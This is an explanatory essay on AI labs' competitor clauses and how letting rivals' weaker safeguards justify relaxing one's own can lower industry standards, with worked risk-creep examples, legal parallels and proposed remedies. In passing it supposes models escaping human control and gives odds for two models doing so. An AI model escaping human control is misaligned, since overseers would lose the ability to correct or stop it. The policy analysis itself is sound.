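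OpenAI's clause remains in its 2025 policy, which the company was still applying in September 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Google DeepMind has moved to version 3.1. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), this update strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened or removed six, but these counts do not show how it affected the security clause.

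### Judging a rival from outside

To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that the policies don't explain how companies would make any of these judgments.

Companies find it hard to judge the capability of even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's closed model is harder to judge, because outside tests often underestimate its capability and published results may exaggerate it. An underestimate makes a company less likely to relax its safeguards, but an exaggeration may lead it to relax them in response to a threat the rival's model doesn't pose.

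The rival's safeguards are harder to assess because many are invisible to users. An outsider can find out what a chatbot refuses to answer, but not whether the operator would notice repeated attempts and ban the account. Companies keep some measures secret for security or commercial reasons. They may also get equally good protection from different techniques, so if a model lacks a particular filter, that doesn't necessarily mean its protection is weaker. Open-weight models are easier to assess, because an outsider can be fairly sure that little protection is left once anyone can download the weights.

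Finally, the company has to estimate the effect on total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase counts as "small" or "meaningful". For misuse, the effect depends on how readily attackers would switch from the rival's model and whether they would gain from using both. Accidental harm can grow even if every attacker would switch. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. Williams and colleagues also consider models that might escape human control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

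A company could be fairly good at each of the three judgements and still often get at least one wrong. If it had an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. The errors may also be biased in the same direction. A company that wants to save money or catch up with a rival will find it convenient to conclude that the rival's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are poor, and that copying them would do no harm.

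### A sudden fall in safeguards

When developers measure risk against each other's models, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Suppose five developers each block 90% of harmful requests, and one of them cuts its rate to 20%. The other four could each cut theirs to 21% and still satisfy OpenAI's promise to be more protective than the other developer. A developer that keeps this promise can't undercut the least protective one, but its own protections can still fall a long way.

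OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase is a stronger check, but it can fail when several companies apply it separately. Each of the four can reason that attackers already have the careless company's model, so one more poorly protected model makes little difference, without counting the effect of the other three doing the same. The clause also has no rule for restoring safeguards if the careless company later improves, so a temporary lapse could lower standards for a long time.

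A company could start a decline in safeguards without being reckless. Meta's 2025 policy allowed it to weigh a model's benefits against its risks when those risks were below the critical level. Meta might have decided that a useful model justified lighter safeguards, and competitors with less useful models could then have cited that decision.

### A gradual build-up of risk

Standards can also erode through a series of small changes. Suppose attackers succeed twice a year with the models now available, and every developer considers a 10% increase in risk acceptable. Each new release raises the number of successes by 10%, and the higher number becomes the baseline for the next release.

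| Releases so far | Successful attacks a year | Added by the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 5 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 61% |
| 10 | 5.19 | 0.47 | 159% |

After ten releases the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. It would only have doubled if each release had added 10% of the original risk, but each adds 10% of a baseline that includes the earlier increases, so the tenth release adds more than twice as many attacks as the first. Five companies that each released two such models a year would make ten releases in a year.

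A rule that accepts any small increase also gives developers a reason to split up a large one. A developer that raised the risk by a factor of 2.6 with one release would break the rule, but it could reach the same level through ten smaller releases without breaking it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of accumulation "risk creep".

There is some evidence that companies' written commitments are getting weaker. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also left weakened commitments out of their own accounts of the revisions more often than strengthened ones. However, the 75% excludes 173 new commitments that developers added in the same revisions. Language models did most of the initial coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The study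 also concerns promises, and a company can weaken a promise about future models while keeping all its current safeguards, as Anthropic did. The study does not show that competitors' behaviour caused the changes.

### Does holding back alone do any good?

The main defence of competitor clauses is that a company acting alone may sacrifice a lot and prevent few attacks if attackers can easily get equivalent help elsewhere. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and strict filters also block some honest users. Anthropic adds that a company that falls behind is less able to do safety research and influence the industry.

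Each company can be right that relaxing its safeguards adds no risk when a competitor's model is already less protected, yet attacks can still be more frequent than if both had stayed strict. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and attackers always use the less protected one. Attackers succeed 2 times a year if both companies keep strict safeguards, and 2.4 times if at least one relaxes them. Once one company has relaxed, the other can't lower the number by staying strict, but together they could prevent 0.4 successful attacks a year. The argument therefore gives a company at least as much reason to seek an agreement as to relax its safeguards.

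Anthropic's argument about research and influence is a reason to stay at the forefront of AI, but a company may be able to do that without weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model is a partial test. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It later released the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively. So restraint can weaken a company's competitive position without ruining the company, at least if the company is very large and the pause is limited.

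The defence that other developers' models already pose the same risk works best for deliberate misuse, when a comparable open-weight model is available and attackers can use it easily. It works poorly for accidents, because a company's safeguards protect its own users whatever its competitors do. A company that relies on this defence should therefore apply it to one kind of harm at a time. Under OpenAI's clause, the company adjusts safeguards only in the relevant capability area.

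### Trains, laboratories and asbestos

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like a competitor clause, it compares a new system with existing ones, but it uses good systems as the minimum, so a railway that is safer than required can raise the standard for the next. A competitor clause can lower the standard because it allows comparison with a badly protected model. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

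An AI version of GAMAB would require a new model's safeguards to be at least as good as the best on any comparable model. This would prevent the sudden fall, but the total risk could still grow, because attackers can do more harm with whatever gets past equally good safeguards if the new model is more capable.

Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel to AI. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may reasonably think that another laboratory joining them adds less risk than work on a new virus would. But strict regulation limits how much risk each of these laboratories can add, whereas AI companies mostly write their own safety policies.

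The law on harms with several sufficient causes is less favourable to developers. In the asbestos case described earlier, some courts would hold every mine liable even though no single company's precautions would have saved the worker. Williams and colleagues think the same reasoning might apply when several AI models contribute to harming one person, for example by producing sexual images without consent. They also suggest that a company takes on extra legal risk if it introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor weakened its own. The company can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable when it once took measures to prevent it.

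The asbestos comparison fits best when the attacker used several models. Often the attacker will have used only one, even though a rival's model was available. The developer of the model used then has a weaker excuse than a mine owner, because only its model contributed to the harm. It is uncertain how courts would treat such a case, and Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis.

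### What the EU Code of Practice permits

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It treats security separately from safety measures such as refusals and filters. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code's Commitment 6 appears to let companies consider open-weight models when they decide how much security a model needs, but it is less clear whether a company may relax its safety measures because of a competitor's model.

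A company can avoid this uncertainty by using a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian law, keeps the company's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. If the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model without further safeguards, and this rule has no exception for competitors' models. A release that used the clause in the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore still have to pass this test. But OpenAI gives no single number for acceptable risk, so the test still depends on judgement.

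The Code also makes it harder to weaken a policy unnoticed. Zhu explains that companies have to reassess their policies at least once a year, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. These duties reveal changes to the written policy but do not by themselves prevent a company from weakening it. A company can also describe its changes so generally that readers miss individual ones. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy.

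### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to report risk against both a fixed baseline and a moving one. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline and be more open about the factors behind the risk. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what others have already released.

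A fixed baseline also makes a gradual increase in risk easier to measure. Suppose novices complete a practice task 20% of the time with today's models, and each of ten releases raises their success rate by a tenth. Detecting the first increase, from 20% to 22%, would take about 6,500 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. Detecting the whole increase, from 20% to 52%, would take about 32 in each group. A developer that tests only against the latest models could find no significant uplift ten times in a row while the success rate more than doubled.

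Reporting the total does not require anyone to reduce it, and a company can also drop its fixed baseline. Zhu found that Google DeepMind once defined its threshold for AI research relative to the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, using a doubling of that rate as an example. The company later replaced that period's rate with an unspecified "historical" rate.

A limit on cumulative risk would require action once the total got too high. With a limit of three successful attacks a year in the example above, the first four releases would stay within it, at 2.93, and the fifth would exceed it. This raises a question of fairness, because the fifth developer would add no more risk in percentage terms than each of the four before it. A regulator could make room for the fifth release by requiring all the developers to strengthen their safeguards, but this would not work for models whose weights were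 already public. Alaga and Chen advise developers to prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable, which is especially sensible if some of the increases cannot be undone.

Absolute thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, avoid the comparison with competitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had become the first model to reach that level. A competitor's release could not have changed that finding, but it could still affect OpenAI's response, because OpenAI's competitor clause also covers Critical models. A threshold that triggers very expensive safeguards also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed it. OpenAI did admit it, but an outside check would be more reliable than depending on every company to do the same.

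Shared industry standards would address the competitive pressure directly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. A written minimum would stay fixed, but a baseline that follows current practice could keep falling towards the level of the worst company. In the earlier example, four companies block 90% of harmful requests and one blocks 20%, so the average is 76%. If the four relaxed to that average, the new average would be about 65%, and if they did so again it would be about 56%.

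Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs no more. This could raise standards, but it leaves out expensive safeguards, which companies under competitive pressure are most likely to neglect. OpenAI's more ambitious proposal of December 2026 would require all leading developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of shared thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a company would pass.

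A voluntary standard works least well on the careless company that causes the problem, because that company can refuse to join. A regulator could force the company to comply, and could also require developers to hand over confidential information about capabilities and safeguards that they cannot get from one another. The regulator could then add up the risk from all the models and act on the total, which no single developer can do. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It also thinks countries should harmonise their rules, because otherwise governments could end up in the same race to the bottom as the companies.
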